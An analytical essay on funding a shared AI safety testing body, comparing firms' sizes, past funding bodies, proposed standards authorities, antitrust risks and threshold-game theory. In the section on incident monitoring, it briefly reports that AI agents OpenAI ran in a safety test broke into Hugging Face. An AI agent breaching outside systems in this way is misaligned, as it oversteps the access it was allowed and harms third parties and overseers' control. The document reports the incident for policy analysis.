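# Funding Shared AI Safety Bodies When a Minimum Sum Is Needed and Firms Differ in Size

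## Why a shared AI safety body needs a minimum sum, and how unequal its funders are

A shared AI safety body does safety work for several AI developers, who fund it jointly. It might test their most capable models, finance research, or collect reports of what has gone wrong. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before their release. By September three of the largest developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were working on the idea together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They were modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers and investment firms. Hassabis wrote that the funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry".

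A shared AI safety body is awkward to fund for two reasons. First, below some yearly income it cannot do its job, or does it so badly that nobody should rely on the results. Second, the firms that would pay for it differ in size by a factor of hundreds or more, so an equal split would be trivial for some and ruinous for others.

### What the firms could pay for together

The three companies' planned body has the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and they hope to launch it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to people familiar with the plan cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), published on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, lists the body's intended tasks: supporting outside testing before a model goes into use, setting rules for reporting safety and security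 incidents, clarifying what the laboratories' voluntary promises require, and creating a system for qualifying auditors. These tasks have different economics, so it helps to consider them separately.

A testing body examines models and reports what they can do and how well their safeguards hold. The firm whose model is tested learns of faults it can fix and gets a result it can show to customers, insurers and regulators. The body can withhold these benefits from a firm that has not paid by declining to test its models. Other benefits reach everyone, whether or not they paid. Once the body publishes a method, anyone can use it. If it catches a dangerous model in time, the public is spared an accident, and all other developers, including those that gave nothing, are spared the loss of trust and the hasty legislation that might have followed.

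Strictly defined, a public good is something nobody can be prevented from using, and one person's use leaves no less of it for others. Here it is enough to call something a public good if a firm benefits from it whether or not the firm has paid. Free-riding means benefiting from the body while leaving others to pay for it. A free-rider need not be cynical. A firm may sincerely think the body is worth having and still notice that its own payment makes no difference to whether the body exists.

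A research fund is the joint project closest to the textbook case. If a grant leads to a published technique for detecting that a model is concealing something, every developer can adopt it as soon as it is published. The funder itself gains only some say over the topics, early access to drafts, and contact with researchers it may later want to hire.

An incident-monitoring service is harder to classify. It would gather reports of failures and near misses, work out their causes and warn the other firms. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in support of "a great culture of transparent reporting" about accidents. Such a service would be useful after incidents like one 李 mentions, in which AI agents that OpenAI was running in a safety test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code.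 Any developer that runs agents in tests has reason to want to know how that happened. The service could send its warnings only to paying members, which would make it what economists call a club good (members share it freely, and outsiders can be kept out). Excluding other firms would be easy but probably foolish, since a firm that misses a warning may cause an accident that harms everyone.

Restricting the warnings also hurts the service, which needs reports from as many firms as possible. A firm that reports everything is useful even if it pays nothing. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, have already pledged to allow some independent testing and to give early warnings, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The pledge has no common budget behind it.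 Google and Meta did not sign, but any warning that becomes public will help them too.

### Where the minimum comes from

The threshold is the yearly sum below which the shared body cannot do its job. It exists because much of the cost is fixed, meaning the body must pay it before testing any models.

The need for a minimum sum is clearest in secure access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors interview staff and see model internals, training processes, governance papers and records of how a company allocates its computing. Holding this material would make the body a target for thieves, so it would need security roughly as good as the laboratories' own. Paying for only half of that security would leave the material unprotected.

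A testing body also needs computing. Anthropic spent $8.9bn on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reports from the company's share prospectus. One hundredth of that rate is about $180m a year. A testing body does not train frontier models and may need much less than a hundredth. Developers might also lend it machines, though it would then depend on the firms it tests. Anthropic blamed its operating loss in the third quarter mainly on computing bought under short-term commitments, which, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals. A body that has to raise its budget afresh every year cannot safely sign a multi-year deal, so uncertainty about next year's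 contributions raises the minimum sum it needs this year.

The staff are scarce because the laboratories want the same people. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and revenue of more than $6.6m per employee over the preceding twelve months, by the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). An employer with that much revenue per employee can outbid most charities and government offices. A handful of good people would not be enough either, since Brundage and colleagues ask for deep expertise in evaluation, safety, security and governance together, and suggest consortia where one organisation lacks the range.

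Finally, the body must be ready all year. A finding about a model can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore combine periodic deep assessments with reviews after each major release or serious incident, and with continuous automated monitoring. Readiness costs money even in quiet weeks. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays.

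The threshold can be hard or soft, depending on how sharply the work fails when money runs short. Let *G* be the total that the firms pay in a year, *T* the threshold, and *v* the yearly value of a working body to a given firm. With a hard threshold, the firm gets *v* if *G* is at least *T*, and nothing otherwise. A contribution that leaves the total short is therefore wasted unless someone refunds it, and the dollar that completes the sum is worth all of *v* to the firm. With a soft threshold, the firm gets *v* × *q*(*G*), where the quality *q* rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the money comes in, so every dollar adds a little value.

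A research fund has little need for a minimum sum, because half the budget pays for about half the grants. The exception is experiments that need a large block of computing at once. Incident monitoring needs a small minimum sum to pay for a staffed desk, a secure channel and someone competent to analyse the reports. Above that minimum, a shortfall reduces its value only gradually, and the number of firms that report probably matters more than the last million dollars.

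Testing is nearest to the hard case, though it has several thresholds rather than one. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best of current practice. The next, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on what the company says about itself. The two highest are not yet feasible. Each higher level probably needs a new block of spending, and a sum that falls between two levels buys little more than the lower one. The thresholds also move as models improve, so a sum that was enough for last year's models may be too little for this year's. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models, but 李 reports that some members of the working group on the new authority doubt that the Center has the resources for what testing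 now involves.

### How large the firms are

Dividing a budget by firm size requires an assessment base, the quantity used to calculate each firm's payment. Revenue is the obvious candidate. Others are capital spending (on long-lived assets, chiefly data centres and their equipment) and training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $357.3bn in the first nine months of 2026, including $127.6bn in the third quarter, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Its capital spending was $51.4bn in that quarter, and it expects to spend $195bn to $205bn for the year, a forecast that TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) reports as unchanged. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are similar in scale. Their audited accounts show revenue of $282bn for Microsoft in the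 year to June 2025, and of $638bn for Amazon and $165bn for Meta in 2024. In those periods they spent roughly $65bn, $83bn and $37bn on property and equipment. All three have grown since, so these figures indicate only the order of magnitude.

Anthropic and OpenAI are much smaller than Alphabet and are growing fast. The table compares their latest quarter with Alphabet's and shows roughly how long each firm takes to bring in $100m of revenue.

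| Firm | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Time to bring in $100m | Standing of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $127.6bn | under 2 hours | company results, unaudited |
| Anthropic | $17.0bn | 13 hours | share prospectus, unaudited |
| OpenAI | $10bn | 22 hours | one unnamed person |

The last column matters once money depends on these figures. American securities rules require an audit of yearly accounts but only a lighter review of quarterly ones, so Anthropic's yearly figures are more reliable than its quarterly ones. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also states that the information in it "is not complete and may be changed". OpenAI has no public filing. Its $10bn figure comes from an anonymous source who spoke to Bloomberg after a call with investors, in a story carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly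 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment.

OpenAI's annualised revenue is even less certain. *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the company had indicated $70bn for September, then told investors that the figure was $20bn lower. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people who put it at $50bn again at the end of November. The measure combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives $40bn. A body that charged by revenue could therefore base OpenAI's fee on $40bn, $50bn or $70bn in the same autumn.

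Requiring audited figures would not settle this, because they are old. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $4.59bn in all of 2025 and $33.24bn in the first nine months of 2026. A bill based on the last audited year would charge Anthropic as if it were a small fraction of its present size.

Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners, whereas OpenAI includes only its own share of some such sales, according to a Russian report on their results, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Anthropic's payments to Google for computing are also revenue for Google, so a charge on revenue can fall twice on the same customer's dollar.

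Which revenue to count matters more than how to count it. If Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI split a budget by total revenue for the third quarter, Alphabet would pay 83 percent, Anthropic 11 and OpenAI 6. But most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising. If Alphabet counted only the $30.7bn earned that quarter by Google Cloud, its division that rents out computing and sells AI services, the split would be 53, 29 and 17. Neither base is clearly right, because Google Cloud sells much that has little to do with frontier AI, and Google's AI models also serve its search engine, whose revenue the narrower base leaves out.

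Capital spending is biased differently, because it counts firms that own data centres and largely misses firms that rent them. Anthropic has commitments of about $895bn, almost all for computing and infrastructure, and OpenAI has committed to around $750bn by the end of the decade, but these sums are spread over years and are not comparable with one year's capital spending at Alphabet. Training compute would be closer to the risk a testing body is meant to examine, but developers seldom publish it.

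Size is also an imperfect guide to the ability to pay. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9bn in the third quarter, more than its revenue, according to a source cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Still, a share of $100m is small compared with losses or revenues of that scale, so a large developer that refuses to pay it is unlikely to be refusing because it can't afford it.

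The sum is large for small developers. Mistral and Cohere are private companies, and Cohere's annualised revenue was only about $100m in the spring of 2025, according to press accounts at the time. Anthropic's past revenue is better documented, at $41m in 2023 and $386m in 2024 in the figures that Financial Express reproduces. Alphabet now takes in more than $41m an hour. A firm of Anthropic's size in 2024 would have to give up about a quarter of its revenue to provide $100m alone.

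### Five invented firms

Real figures are too unsettled for comparing payment rules, so an example is easier to work with. Suppose a testing body has a hard threshold of $100m a year, and five firms, A to E, could pay for it. Each firm makes up a share of the industry and places a yearly value on having the body operate.

| Firm | Share of industry size | Yearly value of the body to the firm | Share of total value |
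|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $80m | 46% |
| B | 30% | $50m | 29% |
| C | 12% | $30m | 17% |
| D | 6% | $10m | 6% |
| E | 2% | $5m | 3% |

The values add up to $175m, so the five firms together would gain $75m a year from a body that costs $100m. But no firm values it at as much as $100m, so none would pay for it alone. The values of B, C, D and E come to $95m, just short of the cost, so they would need a contribution from A. The two columns of shares are close but not identical. C values the body more than its size would suggest, and A values it somewhat less.

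A firm can gain by contributing here because of the hard threshold. If the body's quality instead rose in proportion to its funding, reaching full quality at $100m, each dollar from A would bring 80 cents of benefit to A and $1.75 to the five firms together. No firm would then gain by contributing, however much the others gave.

All these numbers are invented, and they make the problem easier than it really is in at least two ways. A real small developer's share of industry revenue may be far below E's 2 percent. The example also assumes that everyone knows what the body is worth to each firm, whereas real firms keep such valuations private and have a motive to understate them if they determine how much each firm pays.

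It also assumes that every value is positive. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, publicly opposed a joint public and private AI regulator that the White House had been considering, as 李 reports, so a very large firm may put the value of a shared body near zero. For a small firm, the value could be negative. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times. His company signed the pledge on independent testing, so his complaint is less about testing than about who writes the rules. A firm that expects its larger rivals to write them might pay to prevent the body's creation.

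## How AI safety bodies have been paid for so far

Developers have paid for shared safety work since 2023, but voluntarily, in small amounts and without publishing how they split the cost. Governments and philanthropists have provided the larger sums. Four organisations have a record long enough to examine. The Frontier Model Forum is the industry's association for frontier safety, and the AI Safety Fund gives research grants. METR, a Californian nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do unaided. The Alignment Project is a British government fund for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

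| Body | Who paid | How much | Who controls the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | member firms | $2m in financial year 2024, $3m in 2025 | a board of six member-firm executives |
| AI Safety Fund | four developers and four philanthropic donors | $10m to $12m in all | an outside administrator until 2025, then the Forum |
| METR | philanthropic donors | about $17m from its largest known grant, in 2024 | METR |
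| Alignment Project | public bodies, developers and philanthropists | £15m at its launch in 2025, £27m by early 2026 | the UK AI Security Institute |

None of the four has published a rule that ties a developer's payment to its size.

### The industry's own association

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The income figures in the table are rounded and come from the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, takes in $3m about every three minutes. The annual report does not give each member's payment or explain how the Forum sets its dues. An equal split of $3m among the six members would be $500,000 each.

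The board has one executive from each of the six firms and nobody from outside the industry. Anthropic therefore formally has the same say as Google, regardless of how much each pays. Most of the six executives work in policy or public affairs.

The Forum spent 55 percent of its outlay on programmes in one of the two years and 61 percent in the other, and most of the rest on administration. Its programmes cost less than $2m a year, even if it spent all its income. With that money it ran working groups on biological risk and published briefs and technical reports on how to assess and contain dangerous capabilities. It also arranged an agreement, signed in March 2025, under which members tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Experts from the member firms and elsewhere also contributed time, which is not counted in the Forum's income.

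All this work has a low threshold because it needs neither a cluster of chips nor secure storage for other companies' models. The low cost has also let the Forum's members avoid arguing over how firms of different sizes should split the cost. In the example of five invented firms, an equal split of $3m would cost each firm $600,000, which even E could afford. An equal split of $100m would cost each firm $20m, twice what the testing body is worth to D and four times what it is worth to E. So the Forum's survival is weak evidence that its members could agree on how to pay for a testing body.

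To join the Forum, a firm must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, that it has a record of safety work, and that it intends to contribute. A firm as small as E might not qualify, so the Forum may never have had to decide what such a firm should pay.

### A research fund that changed hands

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with money from the Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies and from philanthropists. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives its size as more than $10m, and the annual report gives it as $12m. The philanthropic donors are Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, and three grant-making organisations: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. Neither document gives the split between the companies and the philanthropists.

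That missing split limits what anyone can conclude from the Fund. If the philanthropists gave a tenth, four competing developers can raise $9m or more together voluntarily. But if the philanthropists gave most of the money, the Fund is only evidence that developers will add their names and a little money to something others have largely paid for.

The Fund gave $4m to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2m to 11 in its second, in November 2025, so the average grant rose from about $330,000 to more than $470,000. One grant paid for a test of whether AI models can help with dangerous laboratory work on viruses. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, wrote 322 questions for it, with original photographs and micrographs, and made the set available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Amazon and Meta do not appear on the Fund's list of supporters, but their safety teams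 can presumably use the test as freely as anyone else's. The two firms need not have planned this, since they joined the Forum after the Fund began.

Control of the Fund has moved closer to the companies. An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described the Fund as "administered independently by Meridian Prime", and the annual report names the Meridian Institute, an outside charity, as the first manager. In June 2025 the Institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the Fund itself, which ended the separation that the founders had set up in 2023. The Forum, whose whole board comes from six developers, now manages a fund meant to support, among other things, third-party evaluations of those developers' models. There is no sign that the Forum has used this position to steer grants away from awkward subjects.

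The Fund's two rounds of grants paid out a little over $9.2m of the $12m, so less than $3m can remain, even before administrative costs. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrowly defined projects that address urgent bottlenecks. Neither the annual report nor the Fund's page mentions a new round of contributions. The companies gave once, to a project that could use any amount, which is much easier than promising a fixed sum every year to a body that fails without it.

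### Outside the developers' control

METR has tested models from several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. METR says that up to 2025 it had taken no payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it had used free access to their models and free computing credits. Its $17m grant came through the Audacious Project, in which wealthy donors jointly fund large charitable ventures.

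Under this rule, no developer can threaten to withhold a fee from METR after an unwelcome finding. The rule also makes every developer a free rider, in the sense used here, and METR prefers this arrangement. The drawback is that METR's budget depends on a few donors staying interested in AI. Developers also keep some leverage, since they can still refuse access or stop providing credits.

Access, at least, has become easier to get. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, in posts reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Such access makes an evaluator's work cheaper and better, but the evaluator still needs money to pay its staff.

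Britain combines government, company and philanthropic money. The government funds the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, and gave it an initial £100m in 2023. In July 2025 the Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15m from backers including Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud division, which contributed computing. By February 2026 the British government put the project's total funding at £27m (roughly $36m), including £5.6m from OpenAI.

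OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the fund, but the Institute, a public agency, runs it. The state already pays for the staff and the building, so a company's contribution is not wasted if others fail to give, and each additional pound buys more research. This may be why companies have found the fund easy to join. The Institute also tests OpenAI's models, which creates a possible conflict of interest. However, OpenAI's money goes to outside researchers rather than to the testers, and it is a small part of what the Institute spends. The objection would be much stronger if OpenAI had paid a fifth of the testing budget.

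### Who does the evaluations, and who funds them

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines how much of the testing comes from outside the developers, which totals for individual bodies don't show. It uses 75 public system cards for frontier models, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests. The paper lists every evaluation cited in the cards and traces each one to the organisation that carried it out, and then to that organisation's funders.

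Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68 percent were internal, meaning that developers had tested their own models. That leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or roughly two for each card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some developers help fund organisations that evaluate their models. The industry therefore already has something like a shared testing service, though it is limited and has no common budget. If one of the recurring evaluators closed, several developers would lose an outside check.

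These evaluators get their funding from the same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some overlap would occur even if funders and evaluators were matched at random, but the researchers found that the funding was significantly more concentrated than random matching would produce.

The result is useful, but it counts evaluations rather than money or effort. A short questionnaire and a month of attempts to break a model's safeguards may each be one evaluation. The sample also contains only what developers chose to cite in their system cards, and the researchers acknowledge that the network they could map reflects only what evaluators and funders disclose. Outside tests that a developer left out of its card would make the outside share look too small, while undisclosed payments from developers would make the evaluators look more independent than they are. The result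 also does not show why a few funders dominate. They may want influence, or nobody else may have offered to pay. The second explanation is more worrying for anyone hoping to raise a large yearly sum, and the paper's recommendations include a wider funder base.

### Hassabis's plan

Demis Hassabis's July 2026 proposal would change both the amount of funding and its source. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, frontier developers would show their models to a new American standards body up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in cyber attack, biology and deception. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States, regardless of where they were made or whether they were openly released. The body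 could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

Industry would pay for the body, but most of its board members would be independent. Hassabis wants the board to include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and other recognised experts, along with representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. At the Forum, by contrast, the firms that pay hold every board seat.

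He justified the large budget by the need for first-rate staff and enough computing for testing, but he has not published a figure or a formula. Timing is also a problem. The body would have to pay its largest start-up costs, for security, experts and computing, during the voluntary stage, when a firm can refuse to take part and lose little. Charging a fee would be easier later, when developers could not sell a model without a test and so could not easily avoid paying.

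Hassabis offers reasons to join early. One is prestige, since being tested would mark a developer as belonging to the frontier. Another is predictability. In the weeks before he published, the American government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted.

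If a trusted testing body prevented even one interruption like that one, it might save a large developer more than the developer contributes in a year. Anthropic took in about $185m a day in the third quarter. A freeze on some of its models would cost it only part of that, and customers who have to wait may still buy later. A developer of Cohere's size, which has not faced an emergency order over its models, has less to gain.

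Hassabis hoped the body would be working before the end of the year. He has since stepped down from running Google's AI and is now chair of Google DeepMind, with more time for policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). On 4 December he backed a set of principles that the British king presented in London. Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia attended. One principle is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". This could reasonably introduce a rule for sharing costs, but nobody has attached one.

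### The reported Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three companies that took up Hassabis's idea, first wanted a body under federal oversight. Citing The Information, Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 gives more weight to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and adds that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. As a result, the companies plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight.

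Many accounts of the plan are based on that single report, which relied on unnamed sources, and Stan notes that her own outlet had not verified it. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI directly confirmed part of the plan on 15 September, when it said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. It did not announce a budget, a membership list or a formula.

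According to 李, the working group had not settled who could join, whether the Authority would test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the Commerce Department's testing centre. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. The possible leaders the group had discussed included the former White House adviser Sriram Krishnan and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. For scientific adviser, it had considered Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Commerce Department's centre. Some of the candidates had not been formally approached. Appointing Barnes or Christiano would give the Authority expertise but also tie it more closely to the small group of evaluators and funders that already does this work.

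By early December 2026, none of the three companies had announced that the Authority had opened, and no funding formula was public. The companies' target date had not yet passed.

Founders can't safely leave the formula until later. Charging Alphabet on its cloud revenue instead of its total revenue would cut its share of a $100m budget by about $30m a year, which OpenAI and Anthropic would have to cover. With only three members, the Authority would depend heavily on Alphabet under either formula. A firm that pays more than half of the budget can close the body by leaving, unless the others can quickly more than double their contributions.

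李 also reports a more basic doubt from a participant in work connected with the Frontier Model Forum, who argued that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding a new organisation that may do little about the problem. The funding record gives that suspicion some support. Naming an organisation and appointing a chair costs almost nothing, but a yearly commitment of tens of millions from each large member would be harder to dismiss as a gesture.

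### The White House accord

At the end of September 2026, while the Authority was still only a plan, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and to make an internal team responsible for checking that the controls work. It will also engage "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the controls. An independent committee of its board will oversee this work and receive the reports. The companies will also meet to establish standards and good practice.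 According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

The accord creates no shared body, so there is no shared bill. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it establishes no common auditor and no single method of testing. Each company hires its own auditor. This removes the free-rider problem for the audits themselves, since a company that doesn't pay gets no audit, and companies don't need to agree on who owes what. But the arrangement has three drawbacks. Each company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has some reason to be lenient. Six auditors may each have to build the secure facilities and expertise that one shared body could build once. And results from auditors using different methods are hard to compare.

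All six signatories, or their parent companies, can easily afford an auditor, which makes the cost of these terms less apparent. A small developer that adopted the same terms would have to pay all of an auditor's fixed costs, with no larger firms to share them.

On 3 December officials met the signatories, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI, which it now owns. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement that followed. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to announce by then how they would put internal controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The language on the board committee is softer, as each company "will aim to" have one meet by that January date. The quoted passages contain nothing about a joint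 budget or what an auditor should cost.

The signatories have promised to hire their auditors before the Authority exists, even though one of its intended tasks is to decide who is qualified to audit a frontier developer. An auditor already under contract may then be hard to disqualify, particularly if the company that hired it also helps pay for the Authority.

In the Paris call, an international pledge separate from the accord, signatories including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit notes that nobody has yet explained how those commitments will be enforced. OpenAI and Anthropic have now agreed to work on standards in at least three places. Google is involved in two of them and Meta in one. With each additional forum, a firm that is reluctant to pay has another way to claim that it is already contributing.

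### The case against a body run by its funders

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei wants a federal AI agency that has the power, from its first day, to block a model's release. His model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses aircraft and can ground them. Altman has proposed an American-led forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries as well as companies.

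Amodei's version doesn't rely on goodwill. An agency with a legal mandate can examine a company that would rather not take part, and it can draw on taxes or compulsory fees. A private body must persuade its least willing member or manage without it. But Congress has to create and fund an agency and can cut its budget, and government salaries make it hard to compete with the laboratories for staff. The administration has also resisted anything resembling a licensing office for AI, although it improvised controls on individual models twice in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's part in the talks on the Authority suggests that the company regards a private body as better than nothing, or as a step towards an agency. Developers could end up paying under either arrangement, because an agency could charge them a levy for its work.

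In a blog post accusing the leading American laboratories of forming a cartel, Aidan Gomez of Cohere accepted that AI needs guardrails and described the dispute as one over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". His charge is closer to what economists call raising rivals' costs than to a cartel in the ordinary sense, which fixes prices or limits output. A testing requirement that costs every developer $2m per model is trivial for a firm with $100bn in revenue but a serious burden for one with $100m. A large firm might therefore support a rule that costs it money, because the rule costs its smaller competitors proportionately more. Axios makes the related point that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through certification, while start-ups do not.

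How far the charge holds depends on choices the founders have not announced. Hassabis's tests would cover only frontier models, so many small developers might never face them, and his board would include open-source developers. But 李 reports that the Authority itself would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need assessment, and that critics fear it could become a barrier to entry. If three large companies control the body that sets these benchmarks, Gomez has a reasonable complaint even if they set them fairly. Low fees for small members would address his objection to the cost, but not his objection to who writes the rules.

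Zuckerberg has opposed industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and ETV Bharat summarises Meta's view as one in which each firm takes responsibility for its own products and no public or private body governs the industry. Huang has similarly called safety an engineering problem for companies to solve. This position has some merit, since a company knows its own systems better than an outsider does, liability for accidents already gives it a reason to be careful, and a single testing body that misses a fault misses it for the whole industry. But an accident at one developer also harms the others and the public, and a firm acting alone has no reason to spend enough to prevent harm that falls mostly on others.

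Zuckerberg's position helps explain why Meta signed and welcomed the accord. Under the accord, each company checks itself and hires its own auditor, which is very nearly what he had argued for. Meta's support for the accord doesn't mean it would pay into a common fund, and anyone budgeting for the Authority should probably assume it won't.

The last objection is legal, since American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing the cost of tests is unlikely to break this law by itself, and courts usually judge technical standards by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But courts have punished firms that misuse the standard-setting process. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a vote at a private association that wrote fire-safety rules. Makers of steel conduit had recruited 230 people to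 join the association and attend its meeting, who helped defeat, by 394 votes to 390, a proposal to approve a rival plastic product. The Court refused to exempt the steel makers from antitrust liability. The case fits Gomez's worry, since an established industry had bought votes in a safety body and used them against a newcomer.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority can bind its members with less fear of antitrust suits largely because a federal commission supervises it and approves its rules. Courts have been stricter where such supervision was missing. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held the exchange liable for making its members cut their private wire connections to an outside dealer without giving him a hearing. When the three companies gave up on a federally supervised body, they may also have given up much of this protection. The White House's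 encouragement would not replace it, because informal approval from officials does not exempt an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. The riskiest task on Hassabis's list is the coordinated slowdown, which a court could see as rivals agreeing to limit output.

A 2004 statute partly protects standards organisations from the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim, provided that their procedures are open and balanced. It does not protect the companies that take part. A body with a majority of independent directors, published criteria and a right of appeal would be easier to defend against antitrust claims than a club of three companies, and easier to trust for much the same reasons.

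A yearly bill based on size can reveal what competitors keep secret. Suppose members pay in proportion to training compute, and an outside accountant collects the figures in confidence. A firm that reported 200 units and was billed $20m of a $100m budget could work out that all the members together had used 1,000 units. If the body had three members, the firm would then know that its two closest rivals had used 800 units between them.

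## Theory: when unequal firms reach the threshold

Economists model the decision to help pay for a testing body as a threshold game. Each firm chooses a yearly payment without seeing the other firms' choices. If the payments total at least the threshold *T*, the body operates, and a firm that values it at *v* and pays *c* gains *v* − *c*. If they fall short, the body does not operate, and the firm loses *c* or gets it back, depending on the rules. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no firm could do better by changing only its own payment.

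### Why the same firms can succeed or fail

In the example of firms A to E, the threshold is $100m and the firms value the body at $80m, $50m, $30m, $10m and $5m. If each firm expects the others to pay nothing, none will pay, because even A values the body at less than $100m. Every firm's expectation is then correct, so nobody paying is an equilibrium. The same is true whenever no single firm values the body at more than its cost.

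Suppose the firms expect A to pay $50m, B $30m, C $12m, D $6m and E $2m. A firm that paid less would bring the total below $100m and lose the body, which is worth more to it than the money saved. A firm that paid more would gain nothing from the extra money. So this is an equilibrium too, as is every other split of exactly $100m in which no firm pays more than the body is worth to it. For example, A could pay $80m, B $20m and the rest nothing, or A could pay $5m while B, C, D and E each pay everything the body is worth to them.

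When the firms' contributions add up to exactly the threshold, no firm can free-ride by paying a little less, because the total would then fall short. The firms still have to avoid the equilibrium in which nobody pays and settle on one of many possible splits.

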